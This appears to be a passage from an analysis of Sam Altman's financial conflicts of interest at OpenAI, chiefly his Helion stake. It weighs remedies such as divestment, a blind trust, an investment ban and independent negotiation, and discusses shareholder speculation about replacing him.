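Selling only part of the stake could reduce disclosure. If Altman cut his holding to 9%, he would still have about $1.4 billion in Helion, but OpenAI might no longer have to disclose its dealings with the company, because the SEC's test for this kind of interest starts at 10%. Brockman's Helion shares could push the combined total back over the threshold, depending on how many he has. A partial sale would therefore need to come with a promise to keep disclosing the deals.

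Altman could put the money from a full sale into OpenAI. At an $850 billion valuation, $4.6 billion before tax would buy a little over 0.5% of the company. He would then have the stake in OpenAI that he says he should have taken, and he would no longer have his largest conflict of interest. The other owners would not have to give him anything. The worry about the mission would remain, but it would be smaller than with a 7% grant.

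A blind trust, which sounds gentler than divestment, would work badly for Altman's stake in Helion. Under such a trust, the owner hands his investments to a trustee, who manages them without telling him what he holds. This can work for listed shares because the trustee can trade them, and after a while the owner no longer knows which companies he would gain by favoring. But Altman already knows that he owns about 30% of Helion, the trustee could not easily sell the stake, and newspapers report every large funding round. Ordering the trustee to sell within, say, two years would be more useful, but that would be a slow form of divestment. A trust would at least stop Altman from voting his shares or negotiating with other investors about them.

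A ban on new investments would be a small burden on OpenAI and would keep the problem from growing. To work, it would have to cover Altman, his husband and the family office, since the Stoke Space stake came through Hydrazine. It should also cover additional money for companies he already owns. Altman joined Helion's funding round in January 2025, the year after OpenAI signed its first agreement with the company, and a ban would have prevented that. But even a strict ban would leave his existing stakes in place, and the serious disputes so far have been about those.

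Independent negotiation would go further than Altman's present practice, which leaves him free to suggest a deal and argue for it. He would declare his interest the first time OpenAI considered a company he partly owned, then hand the matter to people who report on it to independent directors. These negotiators would look for competing suppliers, hire their own experts and settle the price. Altman could answer their questions in writing, so OpenAI would still get some benefit from his knowledge.

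The Stoke Space talks show why a rule should apply from the first contact. Some directors did not know Altman was negotiating with the rocket maker, according to Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*, which summarises Jin and Clark's article. A rule that applied only to the final vote would not have covered the talks, because they ended before there was anything to vote on.

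OpenAI now has fewer people who could take over such negotiations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discussing reporting by The Verge, noted that Brad Lightcap and Fidji Simo, who had handled earlier deals of this kind, were both out by late August 2026. Brockman, whose own investments overlap with Altman's, had taken charge of day-to-day operations. OpenAI would need to choose an independent negotiator deliberately, and could give the job to a lawyer or a purchasing executive whose pay the independent directors set.

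Publishing the conflict-of-interest policy would let outsiders see whether OpenAI already has rules like these, and whether Altman's narrow definition of recusal comes from the policy or is his own. It would not remove any of his incentives.

Different holdings call for different remedies. Selling would be worth the trouble for Helion and perhaps Retro Biosciences, where Altman's stake is large enough to distort a decision. Forcing him to sell Stripe would achieve little, since he owns at most about 1% of it. For the hundreds of smaller holdings, independent negotiation is more practical, because OpenAI needs to act only when one of those companies seeks its money or business. Granting Altman OpenAI shares makes the most sense after he has sold his Helion stake.

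### Replacing Altman

Jin and Clark, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that some shareholders who doubted Altman should lead the IPO had also floated Taylor as a possible successor. They did not name the shareholders or say how much of the company they owned, so these could be important investors or a few small ones.

Taylor responded by praising Altman, according to Business Today. He had little choice, because hinting that he might take the job would have started a succession crisis months before a planned listing. OpenAI's leaders and its largest investors also backed Altman and credited him with the company's success. Their support deserves some weight because they have the most to lose, but they also had good reason to keep any doubts private, since a public dispute would have hurt the value of their shares.

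Altman had added to the doubts himself by saying he was "zero percent" excited to run a public company. On the same podcast he was more positive about OpenAI going public, though he expected parts of it to be "really annoying". Rogelberg reported in *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO* that he thought it was "cool" for ordinary investors to share in the company's growth and acknowledged that it needed a lot of capital. Plenty of founders dislike the paperwork and scrutiny of a public company. The remark raises a fair question about whether he wants the job, but it has no bearing on his conflicts of interest.

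The speculation continued after a jury in May rejected Musk's lawsuit, which had sought Altman's removal. *I'd Be Shocked If Within a Year Sam Altman Is Still Running* (Liverance, 2026) reports that Jordi Visser of 22V Research said on a podcast in June that he would be "shocked" if Altman were still running OpenAI within a year. This was an outside analyst's prediction, not news of a plan, and only half of that year has passed. Altman was still the public face of the company in mid-November, when *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026) described his interview with Semafor about the leadership of the chipmaker Nvidia.

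Events since April have reduced the pressure to replace Altman quickly. Shareholders doubted whether he should lead OpenAI through an IPO in 2026, but the company will not go public that year. He has also handed much of the daily management to Brockman, which may reassure investors who worried about his attention to the business. It is less reassuring for those who worried about Helion, because in the spring he kept fundraising and the search for computing power among his duties.

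Shareholders cannot vote Altman out, because the Foundation appoints the business's directors. Unhappy investors can lobby the board or refuse to put in more money. A refusal has become a more serious threat since OpenAI began to struggle with its latest private funding round, but nobody has reported that an investor has made Altman's departure a condition of investing.

Replacing Altman as chief executive would end his conflict of interest at OpenAI only if he also gave up his influence there. As a director, or as an adviser with the staff's loyalty, he could still recommend Helion. If he left, employees might revolt again, as they did in 2023, and the shares held by investors who now praise him might lose value.

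The two most obvious successors would also have conflicts of interest. Taylor runs Sierra, which buys access to OpenAI's models, so he would profit if OpenAI charged Sierra less. He would need to leave Sierra and probably sell his shares in it. Brockman already runs OpenAI day to day, but he would have to sell his Helion shares and separate his finances from Altman's family office before he could negotiate with Helion as an independent buyer.
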